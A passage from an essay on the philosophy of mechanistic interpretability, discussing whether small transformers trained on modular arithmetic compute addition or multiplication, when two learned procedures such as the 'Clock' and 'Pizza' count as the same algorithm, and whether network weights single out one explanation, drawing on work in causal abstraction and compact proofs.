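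An interpretationist might try to exclude the new names as David Lewis excluded quus. Lewis held that the best interpretation assigns the most natural meanings that fit the evidence, and that quaddition is less natural because its definition has an extra "or". Paul Boghossian doubts that this notion of naturalness extends to mathematical functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Even if it does, it won't exclude the new names, because multiplication modulo 7 has no exception clause and is as uniform a rule as addition modulo 6.

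### A transformer that multiplies by adding exponents

*The Discrete-Log Clock* describes a network in which this renaming matters, a one-layer transformer that learned to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. The network trained on 3,763 of the 12,544 pairs. It memorised them within about 500 passes through the data and generalised suddenly between passes 9,000 and 14,000.

Earlier researchers kept the numbers in their usual order when they looked for waves in networks of this kind. They found a mixture of all frequencies, which suggested that multiplication needs a less orderly method than addition. The new study ordered the numbers by *discrete logarithm*, the exponent that a base number, here 3, must be raised to in order to give each number modulo 113. The exponents run from 0 to 111, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 112.

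No frequency stood out in the embedding in the usual order, but four did in order of exponent (2, 8, 47 and 56). Similarly, no neurons had more than 85% of their strength at one frequency in the usual order, but 496 out of 512 did in order of exponent. Follow-up runs with ten prime moduli gave similar results, and with modulus 113 the pattern appeared for about 80% of random starting weights.

This is good evidence that the network's waves follow the exponents. The study reports no ablations, so it provides less evidence about how the network combines the waves. It also does not claim that the method is the only one possible.

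According to the study, the network reduces multiplication to addition. The embedding assigns each token its position directly, without a separate step to calculate a logarithm. A network that "converts" 9 to the exponent 2 therefore does exactly what an adder does when it looks up the position of 2. Whether we call this a conversion depends on how we name the tokens.

Those names cannot come from the network, since nothing in its design reflects the order or size of the numbers. If someone renamed the tokens by their exponents before training and kept the same starting weights and data order, training would produce the same weights. The table would become an addition table modulo 112. So we could not tell from the answers or the weights alone whether this network multiplies or adds.

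Even a network's frequencies depend on how the numbers are named. If we rename each number n as the remainder when 14n is divided by 113, Nanda and colleagues' main network still adds correctly, but its key frequencies change from 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 to 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36. This gives realists a reason not to treat a difference in frequency as a difference in procedure.

### One arithmetic in two vocabularies

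The choice of names can also affect a network's internals. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial languages. Each language had its own tokens for the 113 numbers, and no sum mixed the two, so the training data did not directly show which tokens stood for the same number.

The researchers first counted the ways to rename the numbers that keep every sum true. They allowed one renaming for inputs and another for answers, because their networks store the two separately. If the input n becomes kn + d, the answer n must become kn + 2d, since each sum has two inputs. With k = 2 and d = 1, for example, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 5 + 7 = 12. There are 112 choices for k and 113 for d, giving 12,656 renamings, and the researchers proved there are no others. Each answer changes under some of these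 renamings, so addition alone does not identify any answer token, not even zero.

Subtraction does identify zero, because every number minus itself is zero under any allowed renaming. Requiring the network to also give the larger of two numbers identifies every number, because only the original names preserve their order from 0 to 112.

The trained networks partly matched this analysis. The researchers trained 20 networks for each combination of tasks. They gave each network a problem in one language and checked whether its highest-scoring token in the other language was the right answer. They also measured how closely the directions of the internal states for matching answers aligned, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

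| Training tasks | Right token in the other language | Similarity of matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.1% | 0.015 |
| Subtraction, answer zero | 77.5% | 0.907 |
| Subtraction, other answers | 1.1% | −0.016 |
| Addition and larger number | 12.5% | 0.843 |

The networks trained only on addition did not match the numbers in one language to those in the other. They gave the right token no more often than the 0.9% expected from guessing, even though they used nearly the same few directions for both languages. When the researchers removed the directions used for answers in one language, accuracy in the other fell by almost 99 percentage points.

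The researchers also tested whether the correspondence was useful. They trained a small classifier to recognise a particular answer in one language, then tried it in the other, where guessing would be right half the time. With networks trained on subtraction, it recognised zero 85% of the time but did no better than chance on 1. With those trained on addition and the larger-number task, it was right about 78% of the time for zero and 77% for 1.

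These results show that the renaming problem arises in practice, since many networks failed to connect two sets of names when their tasks allowed more than one correspondence. The last row of the table also shows the limits of the analysis, because the network usually failed to give the right token in the other language even though its tasks allowed only one correspondence. Even a perfect correspondence would only match one set of tokens to another, without making either set stand for numbers rather than, say, 113 runners ranked by speed.

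### What could settle the function

Oron Shagrir has argued for over two decades that a physical system can support several computations at once. In his standard example, an electronic gate outputs a high voltage if at least one of its two inputs is high. If high means "true", the gate computes OR. If low means "true", the same gate computes AND, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, call computation indeterminate when a fixed system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact about which one it actually computes.

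Papayannopoulos and colleagues separate two sources of the problem. *Interpretative indeterminacy* concerns what a system's states stand for, as with the gate and the renamed adders. *Functional indeterminacy* concerns which physical states to count as the same. Their example of the second is a device with low, middle and high voltages. If we group middle with low, its output is high when exactly one input is high. If we group middle with high, its output is high when at least one input is high.

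Which function a network computes can depend on how finely we distinguish its outputs, which is a case of functional indeterminacy. When we say that a network answered 30, we group together every set of logits in which the logit for 30 is the highest, whether it leads by 1.06 or 0.16. The Clock and the Pizza compute the same function under this grouping, but different functions if every distinct set of logits counts as a separate output.

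Shagrir holds that what a system's states represent in its surroundings determines which function it computes. *On Egan's Conception of Computation* describes two hypothetical arrangements in which the same gate controls a robot arm with two pressure sensors. In one, high voltages represent pressure, and the OR function explains when the arm moves. In the other, low voltages represent pressure, and AND explains it.

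Frances Egan disagrees in the *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, arguing that the gate's response to each voltage is a fact about its causal organisation, and that the voltages it receives are also causal facts. On this view, once we have specified both, what the gate represents makes no further difference. These facts are enough to predict what the arm does, but they are compatible with calling the gate either OR or AND, so Egan's reply works best if we give up the idea that it must be computing one or the other.

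Some philosophers hold that a computation is a pattern over physical states and that what the states mean is not part of it. On this view, the function the networks compute would be a table over 113 tokens, and "addition" would be a convenient name for it. Realists such as Piccinini, who do not require a system's states to represent anything, can accept this.

Anyone who wants the networks to compute *addition* has to look outside them. Three candidates are available:

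- *Use.* If a six-token device controls a turntable with six stops, adding turns explains where the table comes to rest. If a cipher uses the same device to multiply modulo 7, multiplication explains the coded message.
- *Training history.* Researchers generated the correct answers by adding, and they intended the token 13 to stand for 13. The intention is essential, because someone could have produced the same table of tokens by multiplying and renaming.
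- *Environment.* A language model meets its number words in prices, dates and measurements, and these connections exclude many alternative readings. A modular adder has nothing comparable, since its whole environment is one table.

Curtis-Trudel proposes a less demanding answer. A system may carry out several computations under different labelling schemes, but it has only one computational identity once we fix the scheme. This fits the researchers' practice well, since they decide what the tokens mean before they analyse a network, and nobody in the Clock and Pizza dispute questions that choice. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir add that scientists can choose between computational descriptions the same way they choose between physical hypotheses.

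All of these answers are a problem for the simplest form of realism. If internal causal organisation alone determined the function, two networks with identical weights would have to compute the same function, whatever their users and trainers had in mind. A realist can accept this and say that both networks compute only the pattern over tokens, or can allow history and use to help determine the function. Interpretationists who rely only on the table of answers have the same choice, because the table contains tokens, not numbers.

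This problem affects the procedure less. Renaming the tokens changes the names of the points on a network's circles, but it does not move the points or change any weight. A network that averages two points before its ReLU layer does so whether we call its output a sum or a product.

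## When two procedures count as the same algorithm

People can agree about every weight in two networks and still disagree about whether the networks run the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues accept that the Clock and the Pizza are different circuits but count them as one algorithm. Whether they are right depends on what makes two procedures the same algorithm, and the rival papers use different standards.

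The papers also use the word "algorithm" differently. McCracken and colleagues explain in an appendix that they use it to mean the strategy of the whole network, while earlier researchers meant the calculation a circuit performs at one frequency. They add that people who discuss universality seldom specify whether they expect networks to share features, circuits or algorithms.

### Standards of sameness

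The strictest standard requires the same intermediate values. In the earlier example of 3 + 4 (mod 5), the Clock reaches the point (−0.81, 0.59) and the Pizza reaches (−0.52, 0.35), so the two procedures differ by this standard. But most pairs of networks that share a design also differ by it, because different random starting weights usually lead to different frequencies, and nobody in the dispute wants to count every training run as a new algorithm.

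One can instead require the same operations in the same order. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) formalises this for computer programs by defining an algorithm as a set of execution traces, or records of the steps a program takes. Two programs with different code can then express the same algorithm. For a network, it is hard to decide what counts as a step. If the steps are weighted sums and ReLU, then all networks of one design take the same steps in the same order, including a network that has only memorised its training sums. If the steps are "multiply the coordinates" and "average the two points", the Clock and the Pizza differ, but only because we have chosen to describe them at that level.

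Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the geometry of the representations. The ideal Clock forms a circle and the ideal Pizza a disc, but Models A and B both form discs in the layer where the accounts disagree. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circles in both the embeddings and the last layer's weights as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, so comparing only those would put all these networks in one class. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with a disc produce a ring of some width in the logits, because the logits still depend on the difference between the inputs, while networks with a torus come closer to a thin circle.

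Zhong and colleagues identify a Pizza by the pattern of its logits. By that standard, Models A and B use different algorithms. The loosest standard requires only a shared template, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

| Standard | Ideal Clock and ideal Pizza | Models A and B | Disc and torus networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values | Different | Different | Different |
| Operations and their order | Different | Mostly the same | Same, unless averaging is a separate step |
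| Geometry of the first layer | Different | Same where measured | Different |
| Pattern of the logits | Different | Different | Different |
| Abstract template | Same | Same | Same |

The entry is "mostly the same" because learned attention seems to add weak multiplication to a process that otherwise sums waves and applies ReLU.

The ideal Clock and the ideal Pizza count as one algorithm only if sharing a template is enough to make two procedures the same. Models A and B count as one algorithm by the geometry of their first layers alone. The two claims of 2025 therefore need different support, and someone could accept the claim about trained transformers while rejecting the template as a standard. Zhong and colleagues classified the logits of Models A and B, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classified the first layer, so both groups can be right about what they measured.

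### Versions of Euclid's algorithm

Computer scientists have a similar problem with ordinary programs. The logician Richard Shore asked for a formal definition of an algorithm that would show when two programs express the same algorithm and when they merely compute the same function, a problem he called "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such definition exists. They consider only deterministic programs that work in small steps, since a broader definition would have to cover these too.

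Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, three versions run as follows:

- *Division.* Dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and 6 divides 12 exactly, so the answer is 6.
- *Subtraction.* Repeatedly taking the smaller number from the larger gives 48 − 18 = 30, 30 − 18 = 12, 18 − 12 = 6 and 12 − 6 = 6. The two numbers are now equal, so the answer is 6.
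- *Nearest multiple.* The multiple of 18 closest to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, and 6 divides 18 exactly, so the answer is 6.

Mathematicians call both the division and subtraction versions Euclid's algorithm, though there are good reasons to call them different. Subtraction takes more steps, and a child who has not learned to divide can still do it. Mathematicians usually mean the division version, even though Euclid wrote down the subtraction version. They also use the name for the nearest-multiple version, which may share no intermediate states with the division version.

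Whether two procedures count as the same algorithm can depend on which operations are treated as basic. On a simple machine that writes each number as a row of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions become the same program. Blass and colleagues therefore insist on a language in which one can write an algorithm at its natural level of detail. No one has such a language for trained networks, whose weights are more like the simple machine's program. Asking whether multiplying two coordinates counts as one step or as the joint effect of many ReLU neurons is like asking whether division counts as one step or as many subtractions.

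### Sameness for a purpose

Blass and colleagues think that differences in purpose explain more of the disagreement than personal taste does. In one example, a program must apply a function g to a long text and then apply f to the result. It can store the whole result of g, which is fast but takes a lot of memory, or run g again whenever f needs another character, which takes little memory but much more time. Someone with strict limits on time or memory has to treat these as two algorithms, while for someone with plenty of both, the difference may be a detail of implementation. A mathematician who wants to use an algorithm in a proof cares mostly about the idea behind it, although Blass and colleagues do not guarantee that "the same idea" has a clear meaning.

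For small networks, the level of detail needed likewise depends on the purpose. Someone who only needs correct sums can ignore everything except the function. The template is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network with a larger modulus will learn, because that number grows in much the same way with constant and learned attention. But predicting which sums will fail after a circle is removed requires knowing whether the network's signal vanishes for nearly opposite numbers, which the template does not specify.

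### Small changes that add up

Shore asked for an *equivalence relation*, which must be transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Blass and colleagues doubt that "the same algorithm" meets this condition even when one person is judging sameness for one purpose.

Their best example is how Blass sorts exam papers. He divides the pile into small stacks, sorts each stack by inserting one paper at a time into its place, and then merges the sorted stacks in pairs. This is a standard algorithm called mergesort if every stack holds one paper, and another standard algorithm, insertion sort, if one stack holds them all. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm. But if it never does, mergesort and insertion sort are the same algorithm, which few people would accept.

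The networks form similar chains. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate between 0 and 1, and suspected that some networks in between were hybrids. A chain also connects the disc to the torus, because the shape of the first layer depends on the difference between each neuron's phases for the two inputs. If that difference varies at all between neurons, the exact shape is a torus, but when the variation is small, the torus is so flat that measurements would barely distinguish it from a disc.

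Under an exact standard, even a tiny difference would make two procedures different algorithms. Many networks with learned attention would then count as torus networks, since their neurons' phases do not match perfectly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues in effect allow some tolerance, which is reasonable for noisy trained networks but means that sameness is no longer transitive. If the tolerance is 1%, network X can match Y and Y can match Z while X and Z are nearly 2% apart.

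Because there is no sharp boundary between algorithms, there may be no exact number of them in a large collection of networks, even for people who use the same standard. The difference between a disc and a torus is still real, just as mergesort and insertion sort are still different algorithms.

### How loose a template can be

McCracken and colleagues defend their template with the example of breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer writes it with a queue or a linked list. A queue is a line in which the first item to arrive is the first to leave, and a linked list is one way to store such a line. The example works because both programs can visit the points in a graph in the same order.

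If the programmer instead uses a stack, in which the last item to arrive is the first to leave, the program follows one path as far as it can before turning back. Textbooks call this depth-first search and treat it as a different algorithm, even though both searches follow the same template: keep a store of points, take one out, and add its unvisited neighbours. Sharing a template is therefore not enough to make two methods the same algorithm.

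The queue analogy shows that one algorithm can have different implementations, but not that the Clock and the Pizza are implementations of the same algorithm. Replacing the Clock with the Pizza could be like changing how the queue is stored or like replacing the queue with a stack. The storage comparison fits better in that both procedures begin with the same circles, and their scores differ only by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. But that factor makes some sums much harder than others for the Pizza, whereas storing a queue differently, if done correctly, leaves the search order unchanged.

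We can test whether a template is informative by listing correct methods that don't fit it. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem excludes both a table of stored answers and the method most people would use, which is to add the numbers and subtract the modulus if the total is too large. The finding that so many networks fit the template is therefore evidence about what training produces.

Among methods that use waves, however, the template excludes very little, since the theorem behind it covers any wave-shaped neuron. Its clearest remaining restriction is that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. But Gromov's constructed solution uses every frequency, and the number of frequencies is about half the modulus. McCracken and colleagues still list this solution among the accounts that their template unifies. Either the template includes the restriction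 on frequencies and Gromov's solution does not fit, or it requires little more than wave-shaped neurons that together favour the right answer.

McCracken and colleagues also place their algorithm at Marr's top level, where nobody in the dispute disagreed. The template seems to fall between Marr's top and middle levels, because it is more specific than "adds modulo p" (it includes waves and sets of candidates) but less specific than a list of steps. A universal solution between those levels is compatible with several algorithms at the middle level, which Zhong and colleagues were describing.

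### Comparing sets of implementations

Blass and colleagues also noted that there was no natural way to measure the distance between two programs. A later paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), defines such a measure. Sun and Toneva propose another approach for neural networks in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They count two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, so if one interpretation fits a network, the other does too. They aim to find out whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is.

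Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer with a score called *congruity*:

1. They find the parts of each network that do not matter for the task, and change them to produce variants that should still have the same interpretation.
2. They take two variants of one network and one variant of the other, and record the internal activity of all three.
3. They measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activity into another's, and check whether the two variants of the same network are more alike than variants of different networks.
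4. They repeat this many times, with each network taking both roles.

If the two networks share an interpretation, a variant should resemble its sibling more than it resembles a variant of the other network only about half the time, and the score is close to 1. If siblings are always more alike, the score is 0.

The researchers first tested the method on transformers whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four that sort the list first and two that look for repeated numbers. They made 100 transformers from each procedure, with different sizes and weights, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between transformers with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures, and only 0.01 between a sorting procedure and one that looks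 for repeats. This suggests that whether two algorithms are the same can be a matter of degree, which would fit cases like the exam papers.

They next compared language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the two. Two Pythia models scored higher against GPT-2 than the earlier studies suggested, and the researchers could not explain why.

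The last study compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it labels parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which both depend mostly on grammar. This comparison had no known answer to check the score against, so the result is only suggestive.

Sun and Toneva did not test the Clock and the Pizza, but their measure should distinguish the disc from the torus if applied to first-layer preactivations alone. The measure requires a good linear translation in both directions, and a linear map can flatten a torus into a disc but cannot recover the torus from the disc.

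Sun and Toneva's theory also explains why we have to choose a level of description before asking whether two networks use the same algorithm. We can describe any network as a single step that turns inputs into outputs, and at that level two networks with the same answers have the same description. Sun and Toneva prove that if two interpretations only need to match at *some* level, then any two that compute the same function are equivalent. Their own method also requires choosing a level, because the level it compares depends on which parts of the networks the researchers decide to vary.

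They also measure how loose an interpretation is by its *interpretive compression*, the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. A complete copy of a network's circuit has no compression because it fits only that circuit. An interpretation that specifies only the function fits every network that gives the right answers. McCracken and colleagues' template would have high compression, because networks that form a circle, a disc or a torus can all implement it.

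### Three views of the right level

Philosophers can respond to this choice of level in three main ways. The first is to hold that one level is privileged, and that two networks run the same algorithm if and only if they match at that level. Pylyshyn tried to find such a level with his notion of functional architecture, which specifies a system's basic operations. This is the simplest position for a realist because it gives every question about sameness one answer. However, the only obviously basic operations in a transformer are its weighted sums, attention weights and nonlinear functions, and these do not distinguish a network that has memorised its answers from one that has learned to add in general. A more useful level would have to group these operations into larger steps, and nothing in the networks marks one grouping as the right one.

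Realists can also accept a different fact at every level. On this view, it is one fact that Models A and B have the same shape in their first layers where researchers measured them, another that their logits follow different patterns, and a third that both fit the template. The networks' causal organisation fixes each of these facts, regardless of what anyone wants to know. This also answers the worry that realists should be able to agree on the number of algorithms, because they can agree on the number at each level and deny that there is a further question about how many there *really* are.

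The best objection is that facts about whether two networks run the same algorithm are too easy to find. Any two correct networks are the same at a coarse enough level of description, and any two training runs differ at a fine enough level, so "one algorithm" and "two algorithms" are both true at some level. A realist can reply that a claim is interesting only if its level is stated in advance and it could turn out false. Zhong and colleagues' account of Model B met both conditions, and the disc in the model's first layer counts against their account.

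The remaining view is that the right level for comparing algorithms depends on our interests. Blass and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that any worthwhile notion of sameness will suit some more or less specific purpose. The view fits interpretationism well, since interpretationists already judge a description by what it helps us predict and explain. If two descriptions serve different purposes, interpretationists see no need for a deeper fact about which one is the correct way to count algorithms.

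But interests seem to determine only which question we ask. Once we have fixed the purpose, the answer depends on the networks, and a researcher can get it wrong. Under the universality hypothesis, both sides share a purpose, which is to find out whether explaining one network helps to explain another. An explanation of Model A partly carries over to Model B. It correctly predicts circles, a small number of frequencies and a disc in the first layer, but wrongly predicts that Model B will fail on nearly opposite numbers when left with a single circle. An interpretationist can accept this, but then has to admit that how far two networks are alike does not depend on interests alone.

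## Whether the weights single out one explanation

Researchers who agree on what to explain about a single network, and at what level, can still find several explanations that pass all their tests. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data allow only one set of parameter values, given the model's assumptions. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence and standards in use allow only that one. Realists can hold that a network runs one particular algorithm even if nobody can find out which, but this view would be of little use to researchers if complete access to the weights did not rule out the rival explanations.

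### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough to search completely. Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. An explanation has to specify which simpler logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network uses and which neurons compute them.

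The researchers tried two strategies. In one, which they call *where-then-what*, they first looked for a circuit, a part of the network that does the task by itself, and then worked out what its neurons compute. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every consistent way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found 45,543 in total, or about 536 per circuit on average.

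A neuron that adds two binary inputs can be read as computing either OR or AND, and both readings fit every input. Its activity is 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if only one of them is 1, and 2 if both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5.

In the other strategy, *what-then-where*, they started with an algorithm and searched the network for neurons that matched the algorithm's steps. They tested each match by activation patching, copying the chosen neurons' activity from one input to another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match their steps to the network's neurons.

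Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

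These counts overstate the disagreement. The AND and OR readings of a neuron that adds are both rough descriptions of the same activity, and "it adds its inputs" is more accurate than either. Many of the conflicting readings may come from using logic gates to describe a network that works with continuous quantities. Adding a connection that has no effect also leaves a circuit perfect, so some of the 85 circuits may be nearly the same. But neither point accounts for the two different algorithms that passed every intervention.

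Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation be unique. If people only need to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. If they want to understand it, they need stricter standards. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and testing it in several independent ways. They also consider that uniqueness may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

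### Rival accounts of permutation networks

A dispute much like the one over the Clock and the Pizza arose over networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and five objects have 120 of them. The network receives two permutations and must output the one that has the same effect as carrying out one after the other. The permutations of five objects form a *group*, which is a collection with a suitable rule for combining its members. The numbers from 0 to 112 also form a group under modular addition, so both tasks involve combining two members of a group.

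Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks multiply matrices. A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in its ReLU layer, and scores each candidate answer, with the correct one scoring highest. For modular addition of a and b, the matrix for a is a rotation made up of cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the score for candidate c is 2cos(w(a + b − c)). The procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found earlier is a special case of this one.

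They supported this with the same kinds of evidence as the earlier work. In their main network, the scores predicted from two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using only those scores lowered the loss on unseen pairs by 70%. They also reported finding the product matrices in the neurons' outputs.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same design in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but came to a different conclusion. They found that nearly all the neurons sorted the permutations into cosets, such as the set of all permutations that put object 5 in first place. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is 1 or −1.

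In one example, a neuron gives each of its two inputs a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the input's coset. The two values cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts 5 in first place. If the neuron fires, the values have not cancelled, so the network can rule out every answer with 5 in first place. Twenty-five such tests, one for each object in each place, are enough to identify all 120 permutations.

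Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects. Removing the neurons that did not follow cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which registers both positive and negative failures to cancel. Accuracy was 100% and the loss fell, as expected under the coset account. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts. Two groups with full access to networks of the same design each thought they had completely reverse engineered the algorithm, but they disagreed about what it was.

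A year later, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reported a structure that both groups had missed. In the main example, the network has learned five evenly spaced arrows in a four-dimensional space. Each permutation of five objects has a matrix that rearranges these arrows in the same way that the permutation rearranges the objects. A neuron's response to an input depends on where one of the arrows ends up.

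All permutations that send the arrow to the same place therefore produce the same response, which explains the cosets. The matrices that move the arrows form a representation, and this explains what Chughtai and colleagues saw. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they have both properties the earlier groups reported. Each group had described a real feature of single neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine.

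The new account also explains why networks in the earlier results learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of arrows. The first representation needs 5 arrows and so 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 arrows and so 100 neurons.

### Short proofs as a test of an explanation

Two earlier explanations had passed their authors' tests, so Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test. They used a method introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Running a network on every input proves how accurate it is but requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which is possible only if the network treats them systematically. An explanation that correctly describes how the network does this should make a shorter proof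 possible.

For the permutation networks, a program constructs the proof as follows:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the correct answer leads every wrong answer in the idealised network. On the new account, the lead is the same for all inputs, so checking one is enough.
3. It uses the real network's weights to calculate the most by which the two networks' logits could differ.
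4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must get all of them right.

The program doesn't assume the explanation is true, so a false explanation leads to a weak guarantee but never a false one. We can then grade the explanation by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy, and by how much time the proof saves. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that these goals are in tension, because a tighter guarantee usually takes more work to prove.

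Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. Trying every input took 2.2 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. Proofs based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the rest. The researchers found that many of the networks for which the proofs failed did not fit the new account. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of arrows. Proofs based on the coset account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network.

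That zero does not refute the coset account, because the account leaves many of the weights unspecified and the program has to use the worst case for anything an explanation leaves open. Wu and colleagues say they may have been too pessimistic when they turned the account into a proof. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method as described, and the results went in the same direction. An explanation can therefore pass a series of causal tests and still be wrong about the network.

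*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies small errors without any pattern as a major obstacle to short proofs, because a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up. Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with the ReLU layer, where the error bound they could prove was many times larger than the true error. A good short proof shows that the weights have the regularity that the explanation describes, and it allows researchers to compare rival explanations on one scale, but it does not rule out that another explanation would do as well.

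### Stones that add

Hilary Putnam raised a more radical worry in *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that steps through a limited number of states. John Searle similarly suggested in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the molecules in a wall move in some pattern with the same structure as a word-processing program. If they are right, every system runs every algorithm, so it is trivial to say that a system's causal organisation makes it run a certain one.

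Suppose a stone warming in the sun passes through three slightly different physical states. We can label the first "receives 3 and 4", the second "finds their midpoint" and the third "answers 2". Under these labels, the sequence of states is a run of the Pizza algorithm that adds 3 and 4 modulo 5.

David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that a system implements a computation only if it would also have gone through the right states in other circumstances. If the inputs had been 1 and 4, a modulo 5 adder would have output 0, but the stone would have warmed up in the same way. Chalmers saw that this condition is too weak for automata that receive no input, because any object with a timer and a dial could satisfy it. He therefore also required a computation's states to have parts that correspond to separate parts of the system, with the right causal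 connections between them.

A stone fails these tests, while a trained network responds correctly to every pair of numbers and has parts that researchers can change one at a time. Chalmers's reply thus supports the claim that these networks compute something and stones do not, but it does not show which of several algorithms a network runs.

### Maps that do the network's work

A recent theorem raises the worry again for networks that pass such tests. Many researchers now use *causal abstraction* to define when a network implements an algorithm. The network's internal states must map to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the axes, but the definition does not require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and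 colleagues (2025) asked what happens if any reversible map is allowed.

They proved that in this case every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Each layer has some state that would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough room to match the algorithm's steps in the right order.
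- The network solves the task.

The result covers interventions that use only values real inputs could produce, as in most experiments. It holds because a complicated enough map can, in effect, carry out the algorithm itself. Such a map can identify the input from a layer's activity and compute what the algorithm would have stored at that point. After an intervention, it can output a state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

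*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result with Putnam's and Searle's arguments. Causal and counterfactual requirements, which philosophers had presumed would block those arguments, are not enough unless something also limits the map, because Sutter and colleagues' maps correctly predict the effects of interventions.

Sutter and colleagues showed that they could find such maps in practice. They tested Pythia language models on completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Their algorithm records the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. With a powerful map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models with random weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most powerful map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps gave a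 good match only after the model had learned the task.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. On a simpler task, checking whether pairs of inputs were equal, one of three algorithms matched a trained network only about half the time, even with a powerful map.

### Three ways to narrow the choice

The same method could find a Clock in Model B, the network whose first layer Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found to contain a Pizza's disc. On a circle of 59 numbers, each unordered pair has a different midpoint, so a table with 1,770 entries could map every midpoint to the sum's place on the Clock's circle. If any map were allowed, the first layer would contain the Clock's angle. The evidence against a Clock in Model B therefore depends on allowing only linear maps.

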